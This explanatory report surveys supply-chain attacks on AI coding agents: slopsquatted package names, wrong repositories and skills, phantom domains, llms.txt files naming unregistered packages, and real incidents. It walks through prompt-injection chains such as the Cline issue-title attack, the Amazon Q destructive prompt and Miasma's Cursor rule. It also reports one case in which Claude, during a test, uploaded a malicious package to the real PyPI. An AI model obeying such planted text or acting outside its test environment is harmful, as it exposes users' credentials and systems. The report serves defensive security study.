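Many companies add a guardrail to a model, usually a separate classifier that reads requests and answers and blocks unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues tested three guardrails on the malicious programs from the stress test. NVIDIA's guardrail caught at most 0.7 per cent of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's caught none of the 3,452 programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 291, or 8.4 per cent.

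These classifiers classify text by its meaning, and a program that contacts a scam site looks much like any other program that contacts a web service. The program is harmful because of who owns the address, which can't be determined from the code.

Web search helped more. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, the share of its programs that were malicious fell from 50 to 29.4 per cent. A search can turn up the scammers' own documentation, which may be one reason so many malicious links remained.

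The researchers recommend checking every address in generated code against scam detectors before the user sees it. Such a check would have caught every malicious program in their audit, but only because they had used the detectors to decide which programs were malicious. A scam can operate for months before anyone lists it. The researchers also found domains missing from the original lists, and the maintainers of one list confirmed and added 62 of them.

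### What the links reveal about training data

The audit gives good evidence that harmful material has entered several companies' training data and that normal-looking requests can lead models to reproduce it. It does not show that anyone meant to poison a model. Scammers have long wanted programmers and search engines to find their documentation, and what they publish for that purpose may also end up in training data.

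The audit also does not show how many users lost money. Nobody ran the generated programs, and many of the newly discovered addresses were dead when the researchers later checked them.

Some of the links may not have come from training data. In the stress test, requests that named no scam site produced 1,853 malicious domains, 1,105 of which were not on the original lists. The models may have learned some of these from other pages, but a model can also make up a plausible address that happens to belong to a scammer.

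### Package names that models invent

Models also make up package names. If a model tells users to install a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it, which the next user who follows the advice will install. This attack is called slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to an April 2025 conversation with Seth Larson about registries' error logs. Those logs show which missing packages developers try to install, and so which names would be most valuable to an attacker.

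*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) measured how often models invent packages. The researchers gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Only about 7 per cent of the output contained install commands, so they also asked each model which packages its code required and which it would use for the task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages.

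The models invented 19.7 per cent of the 2.23 million package names they produced, including 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented an average of 5.2 per cent of names, compared with 21.7 per cent for the open models. The open models were mostly small, so this gap may reflect size as much as openness.

An attacker needs names that a model will invent again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same name recurred in all ten repeats for 43 per cent of the requests and in none for 39 per cent. An attacker could therefore query a model repeatedly, then register the recurring names before a victim asks a similar question.

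Only 13.4 per cent of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so a defender could not find most of them by looking for misspellings. Using the wrong language was another common mistake, and 8.7 per cent of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

Spracklen and colleagues did not register any of the invented package names, for ethical reasons. They cite an earlier test in which a researcher published a package under an invented name, and developers downloaded it and added it to their projects.

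### Newer models and shared mistakes

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave Spracklen's questions to five newer models. For the paper's latest version, from November 2026, Churilov checked every package name against the live registries and corrected the earlier figures.

| Model | Study | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.59 |
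| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.76 |
| DeepSeek 1B, the best open model | Spracklen and colleagues | 13.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, an open model | Churilov | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.02 |

*Per cent of all package names the model gave.*

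The best open model has caught up with the commercial ones, which seem to have improved little in two years. The comparison is inexact because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the model for a list. The newer models may also have trained on the questions, which have been public since January 2025, and this would make their rates look better.

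Small changes in method can shift these rates considerably. A Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another, as with Pillow, an image library imported as PIL. Churilov's earlier versions counted many correct import names as invented. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7 per cent for eight models, some of them very small. Without a correction for modules that come with Python, the average would have been 32.3 per cent.

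An attacker could reach the most users by registering names that several models invent. In Spracklen's tests, 81 per cent of invented names came from only one model, which limits how many users a single registration could reach. Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models had invented. These were less than 5 per cent of the distinct invented names but accounted for 42 per cent of the times a model gave an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from tutorials that call a package by an informal name. Outsiders can't register all 104, since some belong to reserved groups of names and PyPI prohibits others.

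Few people seem to be registering invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 that Churilov found, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of those had carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders, who also reserve such names.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. This did not noticeably attract attackers. Someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 per cent of each group. However, the groups were so small that the comparison could only have detected a rise to about 10 per cent or more.

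At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. If a registry released such a name, an attacker could use it again.

Many invented names may also escape detection because a package with that name already exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of 823 package recommendations as inventions. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, but with suspicious descriptions or other details. A flag does not prove malice, and 36 of the 179 flags were for a single name, the import name of the Pillow library. Still, these cases show why checking that a package exists is a weak defence, since an attacker's package passes the check as soon as it is on the registry.

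### How this differs from poisoning

Slopsquatting exploits a mistake that models already make, which is inventing package names. Spracklen and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the model, its training or its settings, and who only publishes a package under such a name and waits for someone to install it. Removing malicious files from the training data would not stop this attack, because the model may have invented the name from harmless text.

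*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) distinguishes general invention, where a model makes up any package, from steering, where an attacker gets it to recommend a package they have chosen. Shmueli's poisoned payment guides were an example of steering, but an attacker would first have had to get them published. A slopsquatter doesn't need to publish such guides but has to accept whatever names the model produces, and only users whose requests bring up those names are at risk.

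The damage is also easier to undo than damage from a backdoor. If a registry removes the malicious package, nobody else can install it, even though the model still outputs its name.

### Wrong repositories and skills

Most of the experiments with poisoned documentation did not resolve how an attacker would get an agent to open the poisoned material. An attacker can solve this problem by combining an invented name with planted instructions.

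In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks an agent to download a GitHub repository by name. The address also includes the owner's account name, which many users don't remember, so the model has to supply it. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the commands to download 15 repositories, 100 times each.

The models named the wrong owner 0.9 per cent of the time for five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4 per cent of the time for ten created in 2025 that were trending during the study. Spira and colleagues think the models had mostly not seen the newer projects in training and were guessing. In 27 per cent of the answers about newer projects, the account they named did not exist, so an attacker could have registered it.

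Agents can avoid this mistake by looking the project up. In tests of Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4 per cent of the addresses were correct when the agent had searched the web first. Without a search, 4 of 442 were correct. Whether the agent searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. For one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to download it but searched in 80 per cent of runs when asked to print the command. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95 per cent of runs with the first wording and 10 per cent with the second.

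The researchers then registered an account name that models often guessed for one popular project. They used the account to host a repository containing a script that imitated the theft of access keys, using fake keys on their own test machines.

| Assistant and model | Downloaded the wrong repository | Ran the planted script |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 |
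| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Cursor command line, Grok Code | 17 | 6 |
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 |

*Number of trials out of 20.*

The table's two columns correspond to the two probabilities in the broadcast formula, that a tool fetches poisoned material and that it then acts on that material. Copilot Chat usually avoided the wrong repository, but it ran the script every time it downloaded that repository. Cursor's command-line agent downloaded the wrong repository in 17 trials but ran the script in only 6. Overall success ranged from 20 to 65 per cent, including attacks that misused an assistant's own tools instead of running a script.

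These rates come from a single repository, and models were especially likely to get its owner wrong. The risk would be much lower for a randomly chosen repository, especially an old one. Some assistants ran the script only after the user asked a follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

Assistants also installed the wrong skills. ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, gives each one a display name and a separate identifier. Spira and colleagues asked the assistant OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by their display names. In 127 of 140 trials, it chose an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills whose names were easy to confuse, so this rate is not typical either. They also ran full attacks on three assistants, testing each combination of assistant, model and attack ten times. The planted instructions succeeded in 40 to 100 per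 cent of trials.

More recent training data would help with new repositories but might do little for these skills. The assistants often dropped the word "skill" from a name or turned the display name straight into an identifier. A model could make either mistake even with a skill it had seen in training.

### Invented web domains

*Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for the same weakness in web addresses. It reports putting 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collecting 2.1 million addresses. Threat databases flagged 13,229 of these, or 0.61 per cent, as malicious.

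A much larger share of the addresses, 37 per cent, were dead. Most of these were invented pages or subdomains on real domains, which an outsider normally can't register. Only 10.8 per cent of the dead addresses, about 87,630, used a domain that nobody owned. Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, but this contradicts its own breakdown, because 87,630 addresses can't contain more than 87,630 different domains.

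The questions were also designed to provoke mistakes, for instance by assuming that a service existed. But models also get simple questions wrong. Apostol's *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts* describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 brands' websites. Of the 131 hostnames it suggested, 34 per cent were wrong, and 29 per cent were unregistered, parked or inactive.

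Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains. On 8 March 2026, the models it tested invented addresses on a domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered the domain 23 days later and used it for a site that stole payment details. Another domain was registered 51 days after the models invented it and was used to distribute a malicious Android app.

Unit 42 presents these cases as evidence that attackers are exploiting invented domains, but they could also be coincidences. Phishers have long combined a brand's name with words like "login" or "app", and a model trained on the web would tend to produce the same combinations. In one case, an attacker had registered a lookalike of a bank's domain 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Unit 42 doesn't describe any victims who reached these sites through a model.

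## Surveys of published documentation and skill registries

Experimenters can show that a tool is vulnerable by writing a poisoned manual or picking questions that models tend to get wrong, but this doesn't show how often the tool encounters such material in ordinary use. Surveys instead examine what people have already published. In 2026, researchers surveyed companies' guides for AI agents and the registries from which people install skills.

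### A guide to a website for language models

An llms.txt file is a short guide to a website, written for language models. Common Crawl describes the format as a title, a one-paragraph summary and lists of important pages, with a brief note on each. It lets a model find the right page without reading the whole site. Many sites also publish their full content in a second file, llms-full.txt. On a software company's site, both files are natural places for installation commands.

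Answer.AI published the llms.txt specification in September 2024. It is a proposal rather than an official web standard. According to a report on a Japanese security news site, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* (三村, 2026), Google added a check for the file to Lighthouse, its website auditing tool, in May 2026.

The llms.txt specification includes no way to verify who wrote a file or whether anyone has changed it. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) examined 110 llms.txt files from the web-hosting industry and found none with a signature or a checksum. The site's staff knew of no documented case of tampering as of June 2026.

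Three plugins, which website owners install mainly to improve their search rankings, had generated 28 of the 110 files. The plugins together have more than 17 million active installations, although the most popular, Yoast SEO, writes the file only if the owner turns that feature on. A flaw in one of these plugins could let an attacker alter the files of many unrelated companies.

### How many sites have one, and who reads it

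Estimates of how common llms.txt is depend heavily on which sites researchers count. Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings, looked at domains that use its analytics service. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) covers the most popular domains.

| Survey | Domains checked | Share with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs | 137,210 that use its analytics | 28 |
| webhosting.today | 589 in the hosting industry | 18.7 |
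| Rankability | The 1,000 most popular | 9.3 |
| Rankability | The 10,000 most popular | 8.3 |

*Per cent. Rankability counts a site that has either llms.txt or llms-full.txt.*

Rankability's figures are minimums because its checks were blocked or inconclusive for 474 of the top 1,000 domains. Of the 526 domains with conclusive results, 93 (17.7 per cent) had a file, which is close to the rate for hosting companies. Ahrefs' customers care about how machines read their sites, so their higher rate isn't surprising.

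Common Crawl collected 584,107 non-empty files in July 2026. It also cites an estimate by the search-data company Sistrix that fewer than 0.005 per cent of all websites have such a file. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 0.005 per cent of even two billion websites would be only 100,000.

Ahrefs found that 97 per cent of the files in its sample received no requests in May 2026. If 28 per cent of 137,210 domains publish the file, about 1,150 sites had theirs requested that month. In a smaller test that Common Crawl cites, the marketing company Semrush monitored one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from the main AI companies' crawlers.

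Named AI tools made 19.5 per cent of the requests for the files that do get read. GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, made the most, followed by Claude Code. A bad installation command in a popular file could therefore reach models both through training and while an agent is working. The very low average readership gives little protection to users of a well-known programming tool, because coding agents look up that kind of documentation.

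Some publishers already use llms.txt files for purposes other than documentation. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that 2.54 per cent of the files it surveyed, or about 14,800, are on parked domains, which are owned but not used for a real website. These files advertise the domains to AI agents. A small share of all the surveyed files contain instructions for the model reading them. These can be harmless, such as a request to cite the site, so their presence alone isn't evidence of an attack.

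### Names that nobody owned

Official documentation can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with it. In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli start-up, reported on llms.txt files that sent agents to packages or web domains that did not exist. They started with about 15,000 companies and collected files from 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology firms and Fortune 500 companies.

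Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, gives the total as 8,265 files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, referred to at least one unregistered package or domain. 三村 counts 8,565 files and more than 237 names that an outsider could have claimed. The 237 can exceed the 120 because one file can contain several such names. The two file totals differ by a single digit, so one is probably a typing error, but the affected share is about 1.4 or 1.5 per cent with either total.

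That share probably doesn't apply to corporate websites in general. If each site had at most one llms.txt and one llms-full.txt, at least 4,133 of the 6,214 domains, or two-thirds, must have had one or both files. This is far above the rate in any of the broader surveys, so the researchers' list of live domains may have included mostly or only sites that publish these files. The 120 affected sites would be 0.8 per cent of the 15,000 companies the researchers started with.

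The missing packages were spread across six registries, including npm and PyPI. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the web addresses included expired domains and abandoned subdomains at hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify, where a new customer can take over a name that a previous customer gave up. Carlini and colleagues had earlier exploited the same weakness by buying expired domains listed in image collections.

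Such names can get into documentation in ordinary ways. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, copying mistakes, and packages that their authors renamed or abandoned. It also mentions names that a model invented. Publishing invented names in documentation would make slopsquatting more effective. When a model invents a package name in an answer, only that user sees it, and the next user may get a different name, but every agent that reads a company's official guide gets the same one.

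### Installs at real companies

To find out whether anyone would follow these instructions, the researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages under them. Each package contained a beacon, code that contacted the researchers' server when a machine installed the package. The beacon also recorded which program had started the installation, which program had started that one, and so on, so a coding agent would appear in the record if it opened a command line that ran the installer.

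According to 三村, the first response came within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company, and a second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour. Tom's Hardware also gives four minutes. Schneier and TechRadar say only that a Fortune 500 company responded within an hour, which is consistent with 三村's account. A few dozen more responses arrived over time, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from start-ups. The chains of programs showed that the agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

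The installs are strong evidence that the problem extends beyond the laboratory. Users of these machines had chosen their own agents, permissions and tasks, and their employers had their normal security in place. None of this stopped the researchers' code from running and sending a message to an outside server. A thief would need to do the same two things to steal access keys. The researchers say they did not break in any further, leave anything running or take data.

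The study also addresses a limitation of earlier experiments with poisoned documentation, in which the researcher usually made sure that the agent found the page. Hertz and colleagues ran additional tests with five model configurations and two command-line agents. In some, the task named only a vendor, and the agent looked up the official documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package. This supports the idea that agents fetch such material without being pointed to it, but it doesn't show how often they do.

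### How much the installs can show

Security scanners can download a new package soon after it is uploaded, so early downloads don't always mean that someone's agent read about it. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident in which Claude, during a test, found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI registry. In the roughly one hour it was online, 15 legitimate systems downloaded it. At least one was a security company's scanner that routinely installs and analyses PyPI packages.

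The document was inside the test environment, so these systems presumably found the package some other way. Large companies may run similar scanners. Some of Pandex's early responses, including the one after four minutes, could therefore have come from automatic security checks. The record of parent programs can rule this out for installs where it lists a coding agent, so the number of those installs is more useful than the total. A comparison package with a new name that appeared in no documentation would have shown how many installs to expect from scanners alone.

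The chain also shows which program installed the package, but not which page the program had read. An outdated command in an llms.txt file may also appear in the company's ordinary manual or an old README, and a model may have learned it in training. The source of the command makes little difference to the victim, but having several possible sources makes it harder to blame llms.txt in particular. 三村 likewise stresses that the format itself isn't the flaw.

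Nobody knows how many agents read the instructions and declined to follow them. Pandex observed the result of the broadcast formula for a few names, but none of the factors that produced it. A few dozen installs could mean that a few dozen agents saw the commands and nearly all followed them, or that thousands saw them and nearly all refused. The result also can't be scaled up to all 237 names, because researchers choosing a handful would tend to pick ones that looked likely to get a response.

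All the published accounts depend on Pandex, a start-up that works on this problem and benefits from attention to it. Schneier and TechRadar both draw on the same Ars Technica article, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The companies' names are being withheld while they fix the problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to Ars Technica's requests for comment before publication.

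Hertz concludes that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". The installs support this for some agents at some companies. Schneier expects criminals to exploit the weakness and compares it to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. The two are alike in that the victims rely on a legitimate supplier. But the SolarWinds attackers had to break into the supplier and tamper with its product, whereas here the companies had published the commands themselves and an outsider only had to register a name. The study is therefore evidence that agents trust official documentation, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could alter that documentation without the company noticing.

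### The package that was already there

Someone else had registered one of the package names before the researchers did. Clerk sells a login service for other companies' apps, and its documentation for AI agents included a command that could lead to a package Clerk did not own.

The mistake came from how npm's npx command runs tools. It looks for a tool on the user's machine and, if the tool isn't there, downloads a package from the public registry and runs it. A tool's command can have a different name from the package that contains it. The command would run Clerk's tool if Clerk's official package was installed. Otherwise, npx could look for a package named after the command, and an outsider had registered that name.

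OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a package that fits this account. The entry dates from 24 July 2026, about a month before the press covered Pandex's study. The package contained no working tool. When installed, it sent the user's username, machine name, current folder and the time to an outside server.

OSV's entry calls the package a typosquat, meaning its name imitates a legitimate one. 三村 points out that this label leaves out the unusual part of the case, which is that the official documentation led to exactly that name. An agent that checked its spelling against Clerk's instructions would still have installed the wrong package.

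The publisher's intentions are unclear. OSV describes the code as a reconnaissance probe, and it did much the same thing as Pandex's own beacon, so the publisher could have been another researcher or someone hoping for a reward for reporting the flaw. The publisher could also have been an attacker who planned to release a later version under the same name that stole passwords. The OSV entry gives no number of victims. Clerk has since corrected its documentation to name the official package.

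### Scanning tens of thousands of skills

Unlike an llms.txt file, which comes from the company whose product it describes, a skill can come from anyone. Skill registries are too large for people to read, so surveys of them rely on automatic scanners.

Phoenix Security's *The acceleration curve* reports a scan by another security company, Knostic, that covered 42,480 of about 43,900 skills in its index. The scanner flagged 6,606 of the scanned skills, or 15.6 per cent, as "unhealthy / risky". It also flagged 820 of 11,909 extensions for VS Code and similar programming editors, or 6.9 per cent. The rate for skills is more than twice the rate for extensions, but the scan covered nearly all the indexed skills and only about a third of the indexed extensions. The comparison is fair only if the unscanned extensions are similar to the scanned ones.

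"Risky" is also a much broader term than "malicious". A malicious skill is one whose author means to harm the user, and a vulnerable skill has a flaw that somebody else could exploit. A skill may count as risky merely because it can do something dangerous. For example, the shop owner's skill for secure checkout pages might run commands to install a payment package and use the network to contact the payment company's servers. A skill that stole the shop's access keys would also run commands and use the network.

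In a deeper scan of 3,267 skills in May 2026, the scanner gave its most serious rating, critical, largely because a skill both ran system commands and contacted an outside server.

The scanner rated 2,219 of these skills as safe, 854 as critical, and only 194 as anything in between. Critical problems are normally the rarest kind, but here critical ratings outnumber the intermediate ones by more than four to one. The most likely explanation is that the scanner rated any skill as critical if it both ran commands and used the network, whatever the skill was for.

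The two scans also differ on how common problems are. The deeper one rated 26.1 per cent of skills as critical, while the broader one rated only 15.6 per cent as risky at all. Either the 3,267 skills were more suspicious than average, or the two scans measured different things. In both cases, the 26.1 per cent figure cannot be applied to the registries as a whole.

### What a malware alert is worth

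A scanner's label can contradict its own explanation. skills.sh's *clerk-auth* (2026) reports that a skill for adding Clerk's login service to an app failed an automatic audit by the security company Socket, with one high-severity malware alert. The alert's explanation begins with "BENIGN" and describes the document as legitimate guidance with no hidden malicious actions. The scanner gave its confidence as 29 per cent. A survey that simply counted malware alerts would have included this skill.

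One contradictory alert isn't enough to show how often scanners make this mistake, but when most skills are harmless, even a modest error rate can make most of a survey's alerts false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two registries each hold 10,000 skills and that each registry's scanner catches 90 per cent of the malicious ones. In the first registry, 1 per cent of skills are malicious, and the scanner wrongly flags 15 per cent of the harmless ones. In the second, 16.6 per cent are malicious, and the scanner wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

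| Invented registry | Malicious skills | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few malicious skills, many false alarms | 100 | 90 | 1,485 | 1,575 |
| Many malicious skills, few false alarms | 1,660 | 1,494 | 83 | 1,577 |

In both surveys, the scanner would flag almost 16 per cent of the registry, about the same as in Knostic's scan. But only about 6 per cent of the flagged skills are malicious in the first registry, compared with about 95 per cent in the second. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to read a random sample of the flagged skills and decide what each one does. Reading a sample of the unflagged ones would show how many malicious skills the scanner misses.

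Running a second scanner is a weaker check. If both scanners flag any skill that runs commands and uses the network as dangerous, they will raise the same false alarms. Both can also miss a harmful step that looks like routine setup, which was the most successful kind of attack in Qu and colleagues' experiments with poisoned skills.

Even an accurate count of malicious skills would need to be weighted by how many people install each one. A thousand malicious skills that nobody uses do less harm than one in a popular collection. Qu and colleagues also found that agents don't always act on the malicious content in a skill. Knostic's 15.6 per cent is best read as the share of skills that deserve a closer look, and the chance that a user comes to harm could be far lower.

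## Reports of real attacks

Incidents show that somebody has used suspicious files against real programmers, which a scanner's count of those files cannot show. Companies, victims and the people who found the flaws have published accounts of four cases from 2025 and 2026. People were responsible for the first three, and in the fourth, an AI agent attacked an open-source project while taking a test.

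### A destructive prompt inside Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that many programmers run as an extension to the VS Code editor. In July 2025, version 1.84.0 of the extension contained an instruction to destroy data.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions in the extension's build system. The attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process included that code automatically.

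The harmful part was a prompt in English. According to CyberInsider (2025), it was disguised as a system maintenance task and would have started destroying data and kept a log of the deletions. The surrounding code was meant to pass the prompt to Amazon Q's command-line tool, so the victim's own agent would have deleted the data. The agent would have received this prompt in place of the user's request, whereas it would read an instruction planted in a README in addition to that request.

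According to the public vulnerability record in stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* (2025), the code added to the extension ran when the extension started, but a syntax error made its call to the command-line tool fail. AWS found no changes to customers' systems. The incident shows that an attacker can get a destructive prompt into a released product, but because the call failed, it does not show whether Amazon Q would have followed the prompt.

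The extension had more than 950,000 installations across all versions. CyberInsider reports that thousands of users downloaded the compromised version, which was released on 17 July and stayed available for at least 48 hours. AWS's bulletin does not confirm the release date or how long the version was available. AWS told users to remove that version because the code was still on their machines, even though it could do nothing.

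In its first statement, on 23 July, AWS credited outside security researchers with reporting the change and said somebody had "attempted" it, with no effect on users. AWS updated the statement two days later and acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. According to BeyondMachines (2025), the attacker had also contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater".

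### A public issue and a tampered release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had reached about five million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI helper, based on Claude, to sort incoming issues on GitHub. Whenever anyone opened an issue, the helper received the issue's title as part of its instructions. It could then run commands on a temporary machine.

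The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from an issue title to a release:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the helper to install a certain package. The helper installs it, and the package's code runs on the temporary machine.
2. That code fills the project's cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later jobs run faster. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the attacker's code puts altered files in their place.
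3. Every night, another job builds a test version of Cline. It loads the altered files, which steal the credentials the job uses to publish releases.
4. The attacker publishes a new version of Cline with the stolen credentials.

Only the first step requires a model to follow planted text, and the other three are conventional hacking. When Khan tried the first step on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt, but Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were.

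Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up several times without getting a useful reply. On 9 February, Khan published the details, and Cline removed the helper within 30 minutes. Cline also tried to replace its publishing credentials but, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026), deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously and claimed to hold credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered that it had revoked everything.

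On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release added one line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant, on the user's machine, and left the program itself unchanged. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later but didn't explain in its account of the attack how it noticed the release.

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations the same day. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who considers the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package did not start OpenClaw's background service.

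The damage could have been much worse. The 4,000 downloads are less than 0.1% of Cline's installs, many of which are editor extensions that can update themselves. If the attacker had stolen and used the VS Code extension's credentials before Cline properly replaced them on 9 February, a malicious update could have reached everyone with automatic updates turned on.

It is still uncertain whether the attacker got in through a planted issue title. Cline's account explains what an attacker "could" do with the helper but does not identify an issue that did it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says more definitely that another bug hunter found Khan's test code, which was public before Khan announced the flaw, and used it against Cline.

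The timing fits, because Cline's nightly builds failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of a poisoned cache. Khan calls the issue helper the most obvious entry point but does not say for certain that it was. Cline accepts that its set-up was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

### Miasma's five ways to start

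Miasma is a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to copy itself into more projects. It is a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm whose makers released its code in May 2026. On 1 June, security companies disclosed that Miasma had infected 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. Two days later, it published malicious versions of 57 packages on npm and also pushed files directly into GitHub repositories.

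One victim was Ionut-Cristian Florescu, a developer in Bucharest who maintains a widely used component for displaying tables on web pages. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) shows that the same change reached five of his repositories within 49 seconds. The change added one large malicious program and five ways of starting it to each repository.

| Tool | What starts the malware | Does a model have to obey? |
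|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Somebody starts a session in the project | No |
| Gemini CLI | Somebody starts a session in the project | No |
| VS Code | Somebody opens the folder | No |
| npm | Somebody runs the project's tests | No |
| Cursor | The agent follows a written rule to run the program as "setup" | Yes |

Four of the five methods use ordinary automation. Claude Code, for example, lets a project specify a command to run at the start of each session, so the malware can start before the model has read anything, and a better-behaved model would not stop it. Only the Cursor rule is an indirect prompt injection. SafeDep doesn't report how many victims each method infected, so Miasma is weak evidence that agents obey planted text, though it is good evidence that attackers now target users of coding agents.

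The npm method falls between the two. It can work without deceiving the model, but the model may start the malware itself, because users often ask agents to run a project's tests. Zhu and colleagues had found the highest success rates for that request.

Users can sometimes stop automatic attacks. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) explains that most tools that run commands when a user opens a folder or starts a session first ask once whether the user trusts the project. Developers tend to click through this prompt without reading it.

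An earlier attack, in August 2025, made more use of AI tools. Malware in the Nx build system searched victims' machines for secrets using the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line tools already installed there. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* (2026) reports 2,180 affected GitHub accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories, but does not separate what the AI tools found from what the malware could have found without them.

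The people behind the Miasma worm, or others copying them, seem to be targeting more tools. The security company Dataminr reports that someone has published what purports to be the worm's source code, and that this code targets 15 AI coding tools.

### How Miasma got in and why it stayed

The attacker got into Florescu's repositories with a token that GitHub's command-line tool had created on 17 January. The token was probably stolen through a poisoned dependency. In May, Florescu replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops, but the old token still worked in June because he had never revoked the tool's underlying permission on his account. The token bypassed his password and two-factor login.

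Miasma spreads both between repositories and between people's accounts. Once the worm has a credential, it can infect every repository it can change with that credential, within seconds and without anyone's help. To reach another person's account, it needs somebody to open an infected project or install an infected package. On 11 June, SafeDep found 123 infected repositories belonging to 56 accounts, so more than half were additional projects of people the worm had already reached. Miasma was therefore less effective at spreading between people than the number of repositories suggests.

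Removal was slow. SafeDep had published a list of infected repositories on 5 June, which also happened to contain 123 names.

| State on 11 June | Repositories on the original list |
|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 |
| Cleaned | 21 |
| Disabled, deleted or made private | 16 |

Most of the cleaned repositories belonged to Microsoft or to developers whose cases had drawn attention. Those still infected included a bank's website and coursework by students at the University of Chile. Some maintainers had cleaned the main version of their project but missed copies on other branches, where the worm had forged commits in the maintainers' names. GitHub had suspended Florescu's account during the incident, so his wife had to publish the first warning for him. He wrote that his infected repositories stayed online while he was locked out.

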